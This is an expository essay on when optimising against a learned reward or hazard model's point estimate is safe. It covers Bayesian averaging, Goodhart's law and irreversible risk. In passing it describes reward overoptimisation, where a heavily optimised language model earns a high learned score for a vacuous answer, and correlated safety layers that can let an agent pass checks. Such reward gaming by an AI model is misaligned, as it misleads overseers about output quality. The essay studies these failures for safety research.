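# When optimising against a learned reward's point estimate is safe and when it fails

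## Point estimates, beliefs and what counts as safe

An agent that learns its goal from data has only an estimate of that goal. It can use a point estimate, which is a single function treated as the true one, or it can hold a belief, which gives a probability to every function the data leave open, and plan using all of them. Planning with one function takes far less computation, so it is useful to know when it works just as well. Control theorists use the term certainty equivalence for cases where acting as if the estimate were exact is optimal. The same issue arises with language models, which developers train against a learned score of how much people like a response. Pushing that score too high can make the responses worse, an effect known as overoptimisation.

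### Learned rewards and learned hazards

A reward function r gives each action a number, and higher is better. A policy π gives each available action a probability in each situation. The expected return of a policy, J(π), is the average total reward it earns. When rewards arrive over time, a discount factor may make later ones count for less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the simpler setup usually used for language models, in which the prompt is the situation, the whole response is the action, and J(π) is the average reward of a response.

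Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People can say which of two answers they prefer, though, and a reward model is a function fitted to such judgements. The usual link between judgements and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b:

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

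Two options with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged, and comparisons therefore can't determine that constant, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. The model also assumes that the judgements follow one consistent ranking. When preferences run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors, no set of scores can reproduce them.

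A hazard model does a similar job for harm. The hazard at a step is the probability that the harmful event happens at that step, given that it has not happened already. An ordinary yes-or-no classifier can learn it, a method that *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) traces to work by Bradley Efron in 1988. Each step of each run becomes one training example, labelled 1 if the event occurred there and 0 if not. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits a hazard model to the steps of language-model agents, where the event is the first time an agent chooses to claim something instead of deferring. The chance of completing many steps without harm is the product of (1 − hazard) over those steps. If the hazard is 0.1 per cent per use, the chance of completing a thousand uses without harm is about 37 per cent.

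### From one best guess to a full belief

Several different functions are called "the estimate". The maximum-likelihood estimate is the function under which the observed data would have been most probable, and standard reward-model training is designed to find it. It can be extreme when data are scarce. Fang and colleagues point out that if one answer wins every comparison it enters, its maximum-likelihood score diverges to infinity. At the other extreme, the maximum-likelihood value of a constant hazard is exactly zero after 500 uses without harm.

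A Bayesian agent starts from a prior, the probabilities it gave to each function before seeing data. It multiplies each by the probability of the data under that function and rescales to get the belief, or posterior. One point estimate is the most probable function, where the belief peaks. Another is the posterior mean, which averages the possible functions with the belief as weights. The two can differ a good deal. In the earlier example of 500 harmless uses, with a prior that treats every hazard between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the peak is still at zero, while the mean is 1/502, or about 0.2 per cent. An agent that plans with the peak therefore treats the activity as harmless however often it is repeated.

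Either summary discards the belief's spread. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates why this can matter. A designer writes a reward for a robot that must cross grass and dirt to reach a target, and tests it on maps that contain no lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in those tests, so the data leave that weight undetermined. A belief can keep that uncertainty until the robot meets lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally uses an arbitrary weight for lava, and may drive straight in.

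Computing a full belief is practical for small problems. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses sampling to compute one over the few weights that a person puts on different reward dimensions. A reward model that is a large neural network requires an approximation.

### Distance from the starting behaviour

Optimisation of a language model begins from a reference policy, π_ref, typically the model after supervised training on good examples. How far the optimised policy has moved matters, because people's comparisons usually concern responses from the reference policy or something close to it. Two measures are common. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) define both in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*:

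KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over responses from π of log(π / π_ref)

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ × average over responses from π_ref of (π / π_ref − 1)²

Here π / π_ref is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the same response. Chi-squared is much more sensitive to responses that the reference policy almost never produces. It also measures coverage, which is how well the training data represent the behaviour that optimisation selects. Huang and colleagues use a coverage coefficient equal to the average of π / π_ref over responses from π. This coefficient equals 1 + 2χ², and a large value means poor coverage.

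The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-N, which draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The resulting policy's KL distance from the reference policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. Many papers had treated this bound as an equality until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) corrected them. If the reference policy has only two equally likely responses, the distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large N becomes. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a chi-squared bound of (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), using a definition without the factor ½. With that factor included, going from N = 16 to N = 256 raises the KL bound from 1.8 to 4.5 and the chi-squared bound from 3.6 to 64.

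### A choice between two actions

Suppose two reward functions remain possible. Under the first, which has probability 0.6, action A is worth 10 and action B is worth 4. Under the second, which has probability 0.4, A is worth −20 and B is worth 3. The agent can also ask which function is true, which reduces its reward by 1, and then take the better action.

| Plan | Reward if the 0.6 function is true | Reward if the 0.4 function is true | Expected reward | Expected loss compared with knowing the truth for free |
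|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 10 | −20 | −2 | 9.2 |
| Take B | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Ask, then choose | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 1 |

An agent that plans with the most probable reward function compares 10 with 4 and takes A. It predicts a reward of 10, but A's expected reward under its own belief is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. An agent that plans with the posterior mean compares −2 with 3.6 and takes B.

Planning with the full belief does better still. The agent can ask the question and then choose A or B depending on the answer, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2, or 6.2 after the fee. The value of information, the gain from learning the answer before deciding, is 7.2 − 3.6 = 3.6, well above the fee of 1. An agent that treats the posterior mean as certain misses this gain because it expects that no answer would change its choice, so it counts asking as a loss of 1.

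Maximum likelihood can give a different answer again. Suppose the prior gave the two functions probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the data were twice as probable under the second. The belief is then 0.6 and 0.4, as before, but the maximum-likelihood function is now the second one, so the agent takes B. B is the better of the two actions, but the agent chose it by ignoring the prior, and it would never have asked either.

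### Three meanings of "is the point estimate safe?"

One test of whether a point estimate is safe is whether it gives the same plan as the full belief. This test assumes the belief is correct and measures only what the agent loses by compressing it. In the example, the most probable reward function fails. The posterior mean passes if the agent must choose between A and B immediately, but fails if the agent can ask first. The result therefore depends on which point estimate the agent uses and what else it could do, and we can work it out without any further facts about the world.

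Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the reward function that favours A. Between the two actions, A is better only when p exceeds 23/29 (about 0.79). If the agent can also ask, asking is the best of the three plans when p is between 1/6 and 22/23 (about 0.17 to 0.96). An agent that should have assigned 0.8 but assigned 0.6 would still ask, so errors of this size do little damage as long as asking remains possible.

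A prior that gives the true reward function no probability is a worse problem, because no amount of data can raise that probability above zero. The safety bounds in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) require the truth to have nonzero prior weight, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state much the same limit for their robot. A belief can also be narrow and wrong. In *The Missing Coefficients*, the posterior concentrates on the weights that best predict the comparisons. Those are the true weights if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but otherwise the posterior can narrow just as tightly around different weights.

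A reward model can be accurate on average over the responses people compared and still be badly wrong about the response it scores highest. Liu and colleagues describe this problem as the gap in true utility between the highest-scoring response and the best one. Average error does not determine the size of that gap. The risk is small with two actions, but among thousands of candidate responses, the top one is likely to rank first partly because its score is too high. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the model will remain reliable when optimised against.

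Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. More comparisons of the same kind of response will narrow the belief over reward functions, so replacing it with a point estimate does less harm. But they will not add a reward function that is missing from the candidates, or provide data on the unusual responses that a strong optimiser finds.

### Small losses, and harm that cannot be undone

We call a point estimate safe when acting on it loses little true reward. Huang and colleagues write this condition as J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε, where π̂ is the policy the agent learned, π* is whichever policy we compare it with, and ε is small. J uses the true reward, so a high score on the learned reward does not by itself make the estimate safe.

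This is a looser demand than having the same plan. Suppose that A in the example were worth 0 instead of −20 under the less probable function. The agent that plans with the most probable function would still take A, now worth 6 on average, while an agent that plans with the full belief would still ask, which is worth 6.2. Their plans differ, but only by 0.2 in average value, which most people would accept. The point estimate was dangerous before because it discarded the part of the belief that contained a large loss, the −20.

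Expected reward is a poor measure for some losses, however, because it lets gains on one occasion offset losses on another. As Plaut (2025) observes in *Learning When Not to Learn*, a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. Ordinary online learning adds up payoffs and requires the average shortfall per step to shrink towards zero. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), each payoff is instead the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances, and its total shortfall against a human mentor must shrink towards zero. A small average risk can make catastrophe almost certain over many steps. At 1 per cent per step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is about one in 23,000.

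Averaging over a belief can hide such a risk too. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, one of them correct. If nine out of ten members put the chance of harm at zero and the tenth puts it at 50 per cent, the average is 5 per cent, even though the true chance is 50 per cent if the tenth is right. Taking the highest figure on the committee gives a true upper bound but leads to much more caution. Their method weighs each theory's predicted harm by its plausibility.

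Irreversible harm therefore needs its own limit, over the whole period of use as well as per action. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses two separate thresholds. Under the first, the system withholds a prediction if making it would raise the odds of harm too much. The second caps the increase in those odds over the entire deployment, compared with a system that always abstains. How high to set that cap is a question of values, which the paper leaves to people.

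## Why the average reward is enough when nothing more will be learned

An agent that considers many reward functions possible can often average them once, plan as if the average were certain, and arrive at the same plan as if it had weighed them all separately. In the earlier choice between A and B, planning with this average, the posterior mean, gave the same choice provided the agent had to choose immediately. The same is true for plans of any length if the agent knows how its actions change the world and its belief about the reward stays fixed.

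### The averaging argument

For any policy π, the known dynamics determine how often the agent visits each state. Let w(s) be the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted, and let R(s) be the reward there. The value of the policy is

J(π, R) = sum over states of w(s) × R(s)

The visit counts depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward function, so averaging over the belief leaves them unchanged:

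average of J(π, R) = sum over states of w(s) × (average of R(s)) = J(π, average R)

Suppose a policy has 6 discounted visits to a workshop and 4 to a garden. A visit to the garden is worth 1, and a visit to the workshop is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1. The policy is worth 22 or −2, which averages to 10. Using the workshop's mean reward of 1 also gives 6 + 4 = 10. The two calculations agree for every policy, so they rank policies identically.

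*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proved that the average reward is enough for an agent that infers an expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour. *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2012) states the result more clearly, for a belief about the reward "that never changes". It adds that planning is then no harder than with a single known reward, as long as the agent can compute the mean efficiently.

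For a language model that gives one response, the probability of each response takes the place of the visit count. Subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the reference policy doesn't change the argument, because the penalty depends only on the policy.

This result is somewhat disappointing for people who have worked hard to obtain a good belief about the reward, because a robot that maximises expected reward ignores how uncertain that belief is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point this out, and gave their robot a risk-averse planner for that reason.

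### The mean, and a case for the mode

The theorem covers only the mean. The most probable reward function can lead to a different plan, as in the choice between A and B. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean because probability distributions over rewards typically have several peaks, and the highest may not represent the rest well. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method lost much less value than an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. They show that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, the earlier algorithm amounts to choosing the most probable reward function under a particular prior. But their method used a different prior, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

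In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim argue for using the most probable reward function rather than the posterior mean. Their example has five states in a row, with true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, while the other always returns to the leftmost state. The expert always takes the first action, which is optimal. The learner knows that the three middle rewards are zero and must infer the other two. Optimising the most probable reward function reproduces the expert's policy, but optimising the posterior mean leads to the other action in the leftmost state, even with a prior centred on the true rewards. With a uniform prior, the policy from the posterior mean differs from the expert's in two states.

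This does not contradict the theorem. The learner's model allows for an expert who makes mistakes, so it gives some probability to reward functions under which the expert chose badly, and these affect the mean. If the learner were sure that the expert was optimal, it would rule those functions out. Choi and Kim show that the remaining functions satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Because the inequalities are linear, the mean would satisfy them too, so the expert's policy would also be optimal for the mean. The problem in the example therefore comes from the assumed error rate.

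In their gridworld experiments, the most probable reward function also lost less value than the mean in all four settings where they could compare the two with the correct Gaussian prior. The difference was sometimes large (0.16 against 2.21) and sometimes small (0.41 against 0.50). However, the expert made no mistakes, although the model gave mistakes some probability, and the researchers could only approximate the mean by sampling. In practice, a most probable function that is easy to find may well do better than a poorly estimated mean.

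The theorem concerns averages of reward functions, and averaging the parameters inside those functions can give a different answer. Suppose a person wants a room at either 18 or 24 degrees, with equal probability, and the reward is 1 within one degree of the preferred temperature and 0 otherwise. The average preferred temperature is 21, which never satisfies them. The average reward function gives 0.5 at both 18 and 24 and 0 at 21. Similarly, averaging the scores of several neural reward models is not generally the same as averaging their weights.

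### Rewards on a common scale

An average makes sense only if a point of reward is worth the same under every function. Multiplying a function by a positive number changes how much it counts in the average, even though the best policy under that function stays the same. In the earlier choice between A and B, dividing the less probable function's rewards by ten makes A worth −2 and B worth 0.3 under that function. The average reward of A then rises from −2 to 5.2, while that of B falls from 3.6 to 2.52, so the agent switches to A. Boutilier (2003) identified this sensitivity as a general problem for decisions that average over utility functions. Adding a constant to a function does not affect which plan has the highest average, at least when every plan runs for the same number of steps.

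Comparisons between answers do not supply a common scale by themselves. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, allow people's judgements to be noisier on some prompts than on others:

P(a preferred to b) = σ((r(a) − r(b)) / q), where q is the noise scale for the prompt

A reward lead of 2 with noise q = 1 and a lead of 20 with q = 10 both give an 88 per cent probability that a person prefers the higher-reward response, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. The standard Bradley–Terry model sets q to 1 everywhere. This puts rewards on a common scale if people are equally noisy on every prompt, but distorts the scale if they are not.

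The distortion can be serious. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only the winners of comparisons can always find the model its developer would most prefer. In their example, one model makes a medical correction worth 100, while another wins on two prompts out of three by making improvements worth 0.2 each.

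Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a model that has several strategies for answering questions but can't always tell which strategy suits which question. A cautious strategy may have the highest total reward without being the best on any single question. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the best achievable reward can exceed the trained model's by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. Errors in people's judgements can reveal how strong their preferences are, but only if the developer knows how the error rate depends on that strength. Bradley–Terry models assume such a relationship, which is hard to check.

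Developers can instead ask people directly how strongly they prefer an answer. Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay for one answer over another, on more than 25,000 pairs of answers. Labellers reported that this took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing alone. Training on these amounts reduced the squared error in predicting new amounts by 56 per cent compared with training on choices. This is good evidence that choices are a poor guide to stated amounts, though nobody actually had to pay. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the time people take to answer, and recovers differences in utility better than a Bradley–Terry model fitted to choices alone. A few numerical ratings may be enough. Zhao and colleagues cite a method that limits the shortfall to a constant factor, and the number of ratings it needs grows only as the squared logarithm of the number of strategies.

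### Objectives that are not linear in the reward

The proof multiplies each reward by a visit count and adds up the results, so it fails if the agent's goal is a curved function of the total. Suppose one action gives a total reward of either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and another always gives 4. The mean rewards are 5 and 4, so an agent that plans with the mean takes the gamble. If the goal is instead to maximise the average square root of the total, the gamble gives 1.58 and the certain reward gives 2, so the agent should take the certain reward.

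Applying the curve before averaging fixes this. Each candidate then gives a value to a whole course of events, and the agent averages those values. The theorem holds again, although the agent may have to keep track of its past rewards while planning. Repeated exposure to harm raises the same difficulty, because the chance of avoiding harm is a product of many probabilities.

Ramachandran and Amir overlook a related limit. They measure a policy's loss in every possible starting state and combine the losses with a p-norm. They claim that optimising the mean reward minimises the expected result for every p-norm, but they prove this only for each starting state separately, which is enough if the losses are added together but not if, say, only the largest loss counts.

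Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions and two starting states. The policy that is best for the mean reward loses 0.9 in one state under the first function and 0.9 in the other state under the second. An alternative policy loses 0.9 in one state and 1 in the other under the first function, and nothing under the second. The first policy has the lower expected total loss across the two states (0.9 against 0.95), but the higher expected largest loss (0.9 against 0.5).

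### When reward and dynamics are uncertain together

The visit counts also have to be independent of the reward. Suppose an action leads to a certain state with probability 0.9 and the reward there is −10, or with probability 0.1 and the reward there is +10. The agent considers the two cases equally likely. Multiplying the mean probability by the mean reward gives 0.5 × 0 = 0. The true expected reward is

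0.5 × 0.9 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = −4

The missing −4 is the covariance between the probability and the reward, which is negative because the action is more likely to produce the outcome when the outcome is bad. An agent that used the separate averages would prefer this action to a safe one worth −1. Such correlations arise whenever one unknown fact affects both quantities. For instance, the contents of an unlabelled container may determine both how likely it is to ignite and how much damage a fire would do.

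If uncertainty about the reward is independent of uncertainty about the dynamics, the mean reward is again enough, but the mean transition probabilities may not be. For example, suppose a plan has two steps that each succeed with the same unknown probability, equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The chance that both succeed is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, whereas squaring the mean probability of 0.5 gives 0.25. The agent can therefore average the rewards before planning, but it still needs its full belief about the dynamics.

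### Armstrong's case for optimising one goal

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that some behaviour that looks like an example of this is what an uncertain agent should do.

A robot starts between two squares. Under one reward function it earns 1 for every turn in the left square, and under the other it earns 1 for every turn in the right square. The robot gives the first function a probability of 50.1 per cent and the second 49.9 per cent. Its best plan is to go left and stay there forever, which earns 0.501 per turn on average. Although the second function is almost as likely to be right, dividing its time between the squares would not earn more on average, and the robot would waste turns travelling between them. Someone who cared only about the right square, but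 did not yet know which function the robot would consider more likely, would accept the rule of going to the more likely square and staying there. They would object only after learning that the robot had gone left.

In this example, optimising the most probable reward function gives the same plan as optimising the mean, because the robot can satisfy only one function at a time and both are equally easy to satisfy. Armstrong then adds two compromise squares. One earns 0.7 under the left-hand function and 0.5 under the right-hand function, and the other earns the reverse.

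| Square | Reward if the left-hand function is true | Reward if the right-hand function is true | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.501 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.499 |
| Compromise nearer the left-hand goal | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6002 |
| Compromise nearer the right-hand goal | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5998 |

A planner that uses the mean reward now chooses a compromise, while one that uses the most probable function still chooses the left square. The left square has the highest mean reward only when the probability of the left-hand function exceeds 62.5 per cent. If the extra squares instead earn 1.5 under one function and −0.1 under the other, the square with the highest mean reward is one that harms the less probable goal. How extreme the plan becomes depends heavily on which compromises are available.

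Diminishing returns also make the plan less extreme. In another version, a turn in a square that the robot has already occupied for n turns earns 1/(log n + 1). This reward falls slowly and is still about 0.13 after 1,000 turns. But with any discounting and any belief that gives both functions some probability, the best plan returns to both squares infinitely often. After about 3,000 turns on the left, an agent that is 90 per cent sure of the left-hand function expects less from another turn there than the 0.1 it expects from a first turn on the right. The averaging theorem still applies if each candidate function includes the falling returns. Armstrong suspects that people fear Goodhart's law partly because they know their own values have diminishing returns while the examples they study use linear ones.

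The argument also holds only if the candidate rewards are on comparable scales. The agent will put most of its effort into a function that can reach huge values in strange situations, even if that function is improbable. Armstrong proposes rescaling all the candidates, but concedes that every standard method introduces some distortion. The distortion can be serious. In the choice between A and B, rescaling both functions to run from 0 to 1 makes A worth 0.6 on average and B worth 0.4. The agent then takes A, because the rescaling has removed the information that A might be a disaster. Rescaling is sensible when the original scales are arbitrary, but not when they reflect how much is at stake.

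Armstrong considers the hardest condition to be that the true reward must be among the candidates, without an unfair penalty on its probability. Learning methods often favour simple functions, and human values are probably complicated. Suppose a prior halves a function's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. A function ten bits longer than another then starts with about a thousandth of the other's probability. If both fit the data equally well, that disadvantage remains, and the mean reward will hardly reflect the longer function.

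The true reward can also be missing because of how the agent represents the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values. A weighted sum of those values probably can't express what its designer wants. The averaging theorem still holds in such cases, but it guarantees only that the plan is best according to the agent's belief, which leaves out the true reward.

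### Why the belief must stay fixed

Rohin Shah objected in a comment that Armstrong's essay assumes the agent can learn nothing more about the true reward. Shah argued that if the agent can gather information, planning with either the most likely or the expected reward is almost always worse. Armstrong agreed that an agent should not treat a learning process as if no learning were happening.

The averaging argument requires the agent's visit counts to be the same whichever reward function is true. An agent that expects to learn about the reward can plan to go to different places depending on what it learns. Its visits then depend on the true reward, so it can no longer average the reward separately from its visits. The covariance that lowered the expected reward in the earlier example now raises it, because the agent tends to go where the reward turns out to be high.

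In the choice between A and B, the best action for the mean reward was worth 3.6, compared with 7.2 for an agent that learned the true reward function first. Choi and Kim prove that the value of the best policy is a convex function of the reward, so learning the true function first can never give a lower value than acting on the mean.

Cohn and colleagues confuse the two quantities in one theorem, which states that two beliefs with similar mean rewards must have similar average values when the agent knows the true function. An agent certain that A is worth −2 and B is worth 3.6 has the same mean rewards as in the uncertain case, but its average value when it knows the true function is 3.6 instead of 7.2. The bound is correct for the value of the best policy under the mean reward, which is the quantity their algorithm uses.

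### How much an inaccurate reward can cost

Everything so far compares the point estimate with the belief. Another result compares it with the truth, and does not require a belief at all. Suppose the estimated reward is within ε of the true reward for every state and action, and let γ be the discount factor. For any given policy, the two rewards then give values that differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

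Cohn and colleagues prove this as a lemma. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the estimate, and write Ĵ for value under the estimate. Then

J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy under the estimate. The factor of 2 is there because the estimate may undervalue the truly best policy and overvalue π̂. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible 100 in total discounted reward. For a single response with no later steps, the loss is at most 2ε.

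This guarantee is strong, but it requires a limit on the error for every response the agent could produce. A low average error does not provide this limit, since an average of 0.01 is consistent with an error of 10 on one response in a thousand. Checking every response is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different 100-token responses.

Large errors occur in practice. In an example from *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), a heavily over-optimised model was asked to name a company that gives back to the community. Its response names no company and repeats phrases about ensuring transparency and integrity. The learned reward model scores the response 7.1, while the "gold" reward, which stands in for the true one, scores it −0.9. If both scores use the same scale, then ε is at least 8, and the bound is too loose to be useful because it allows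 a loss of 16 on a single response.

A reward model can also appear accurate because it has been applied only to one agent's behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues used learned reward models to train new agents from random starting points. The models could fail at this in both small tabular problems and continuous control tasks, probably because a new agent tries behaviour that was absent from the original training data. Success with the first agent therefore does not limit how wrong the model can be about other behaviour.

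A limit on the reward's error that holds everywhere is more realistic when there are few enough situations to measure each one. It is also possible when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features and the data determine every weight. With five features between 0 and 1, and each weight accurate to within 0.01, the reward is accurate to within 0.05 everywhere. The robot that had never encountered lava does not meet this condition, because its training maps don't limit the error in the weight for lava.

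## Learned hazard models and harm that cannot be undone

An agent that is unsure of a hazard can average over its belief, just as it can average rewards. For a single use, this average is exactly the chance of harm. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 0.02, that chance is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, and the agent loses nothing by treating 0.01 as the true hazard. The average also gives the right expected number of accidents over many uses, as long as the agent can continue after each one. If it can't continue after an accident, it has to get through every step without one, and the chance of doing so is the product of the chances of getting through each step.

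### Repeated exposure to one unknown hazard

Suppose the agent must take 100 steps. If the hazard is 0 it certainly survives, and if the hazard is 0.02 it survives with probability 0.98^100, about 13 per cent. Its overall chance of survival is therefore 57 per cent. An agent that plans with the mean hazard of 0.01 predicts 0.99^100, or 37 per cent.

This mistake can change the decision. Another option with a known hazard of 0.007 offers a 50 per cent chance of surviving 100 steps. An agent that plans with the mean prefers it, and gives up 7 percentage points of survival. The error has the same direction for every belief, because (1 − h)^n is a convex function of the hazard h:

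average of (1 − h)^n ≥ (1 − average h)^n

When the total risk is small, the gap is roughly n(n − 1)/2 times the variance of h. Over 10 steps the two figures in the example are 90.9 and 90.4 per cent, so a single hazard value is good enough. Over 100 steps it isn't, and no other value works for every run length. A hazard of 0.0057 gives the right answer for 100 steps, but 1,000 steps would need 0.0007. The option with the known hazard is better for runs of up to 64 steps, and the uncertain one is better for longer runs.

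This assumes that the same unknown hazard applies at every step. If the agent used a different machine each time, and each machine's hazard were independently 0 or 0.02, then 37 per cent would be correct.

The difference arises because each harmless step is evidence for the lower hazard. After 100 of them, the probability that the hazard is zero has risen from 50 to 88 per cent, and the mean hazard has fallen from 1 to 0.23 per cent. An agent that updates the mean after every step and multiplies the resulting chances of survival gets the correct figure of 57 per cent. An agent that keeps using 1 per cent ignores what it would learn by surviving.

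### Why fatal outcomes cannot serve as lessons

Suppose accidents were harmful but survivable, and the agent started with the uncertain option, then switched to the one with the known hazard of 0.007 after its first accident. Over 100 steps, it would have 0.63 accidents on average, compared with 0.70 if it always used the known option and 1 if it always used the uncertain one. Trying the uncertain option is worthwhile here because the agent can learn about the hazard from an accident and then switch. A fatal accident provides the same information but leaves the agent no later decisions to improve.

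A surviving agent's own history therefore contains no fatal accidents, whatever the hazard. About 13 per cent of agents that face a hazard of 0.02 survive 100 steps, and their records look the same as those of agents that faced no hazard. The belief of 88 per cent already accounts for this, but a hazard model fitted only to survivors' logs does not and will estimate a hazard of zero. Other agents' accidents can supply the missing data if someone records them and those agents face similar conditions.

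Most learning algorithms with guarantees rely on trying everything, which is unacceptable when some mistakes are fatal. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, an algorithm can do better and needs to ask less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds that such an algorithm must recognise when a situation is unlike any it has met.

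### Safeguards that share a failure rate

The error reverses for redundant safeguards. Suppose harm occurs only if two safeguards both fail, and both have the same unknown failure rate q, equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. Even if they fail independently once we know the rate, the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. The mean rate of 0.1 implies 0.01, which is half the correct figure. The difference is the variance:

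average of q² = (average q)² + variance of q

With three safeguards, using the mean gives 0.001, while the correct figure is 0.004. In both examples, using the mean understates the chance that every trial goes the same way. It therefore overestimates the risk to an agent that must survive every step, and underestimates the risk from a system that causes harm only when every safeguard fails.

Both effects can occur in one system. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives illustrative failure rates of 5, 10 and 8 per cent for three safety layers on a caregiving robot. It assumes that any two layers fail together 2 per cent of the time, partly because they rely on the same language model, and that all three fail together 0.4 per cent of the time. All three layers then work 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.7 per cent if their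 failures were independent. But all three are also ten times as likely to fail together, at 0.4 per cent instead of 0.04 per cent.

Testing each safeguard separately cannot reveal this dependence. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, give an extreme case in which an AI agent must pass two stages to complete a dangerous task. A hidden fact, true with probability r, lets the agent pass both stages. If it is false, the agent passes neither. Tests of either stage show a pass rate of r, so someone who assumes the stages are independent would estimate the probability of passing both as r². The actual probability is r, which is 100 times higher if r is 1 per cent.

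### What a clean record shows

Serious accidents are rare, so a developer may have to estimate a hazard from a record that contains none. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then zero, as in the earlier example of 500 uses, but the record still gives an upper bound. If the hazard per trial is h, the probability of 300 harmless trials is (1 − h)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when h is 0.99 per cent. A record of 300 harmless trials therefore rules out higher hazards with 95 per cent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simpler version to surgeons, the "rule of three", which puts the upper bound at 3/n after n harmless trials, for n above 30.

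With the same even prior as in that example, the posterior mean is 1/302, or 0.33 per cent. The choice between these figures matters more as the number of further uses grows:

| Basis for the forecast | Chance of surviving 1 more use | 100 more uses | 1,000 more uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Posterior mean (0.33%) | 99.7% | 72% | 4% |
| 95% upper bound (0.99%) | 99.0% | 37% | 0.005% |
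| Full belief | 99.7% | 75% | 23% |

The upper bound is a useful warning but a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later calculations can backfire, and recommends using the whole belief about the hazard instead. An agent that relied on the upper bound to plan 100 further uses would switch to an alternative with a known hazard of 0.5 per cent, which would lower its chance of survival from 75 to 61 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism accumulates when people combine several bounds. If a machine with ten parts has run 300 times without any part failing, adding up the bounds for the parts gives 10 per cent, but applying the rule to the whole machine gives 1 per cent.

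A weakness of this belief is that it depends heavily on the prior when there have been no accidents. Suppose the prior gave half its weight to a hazard of exactly zero and spread the rest evenly. After 300 harmless trials, the mean hazard would be about 0.001 per cent, 300 times lower than the earlier figure. A developer cannot tell from the data which prior is right, and so needs an independent reason to think the activity might be completely safe before using the lower figure.

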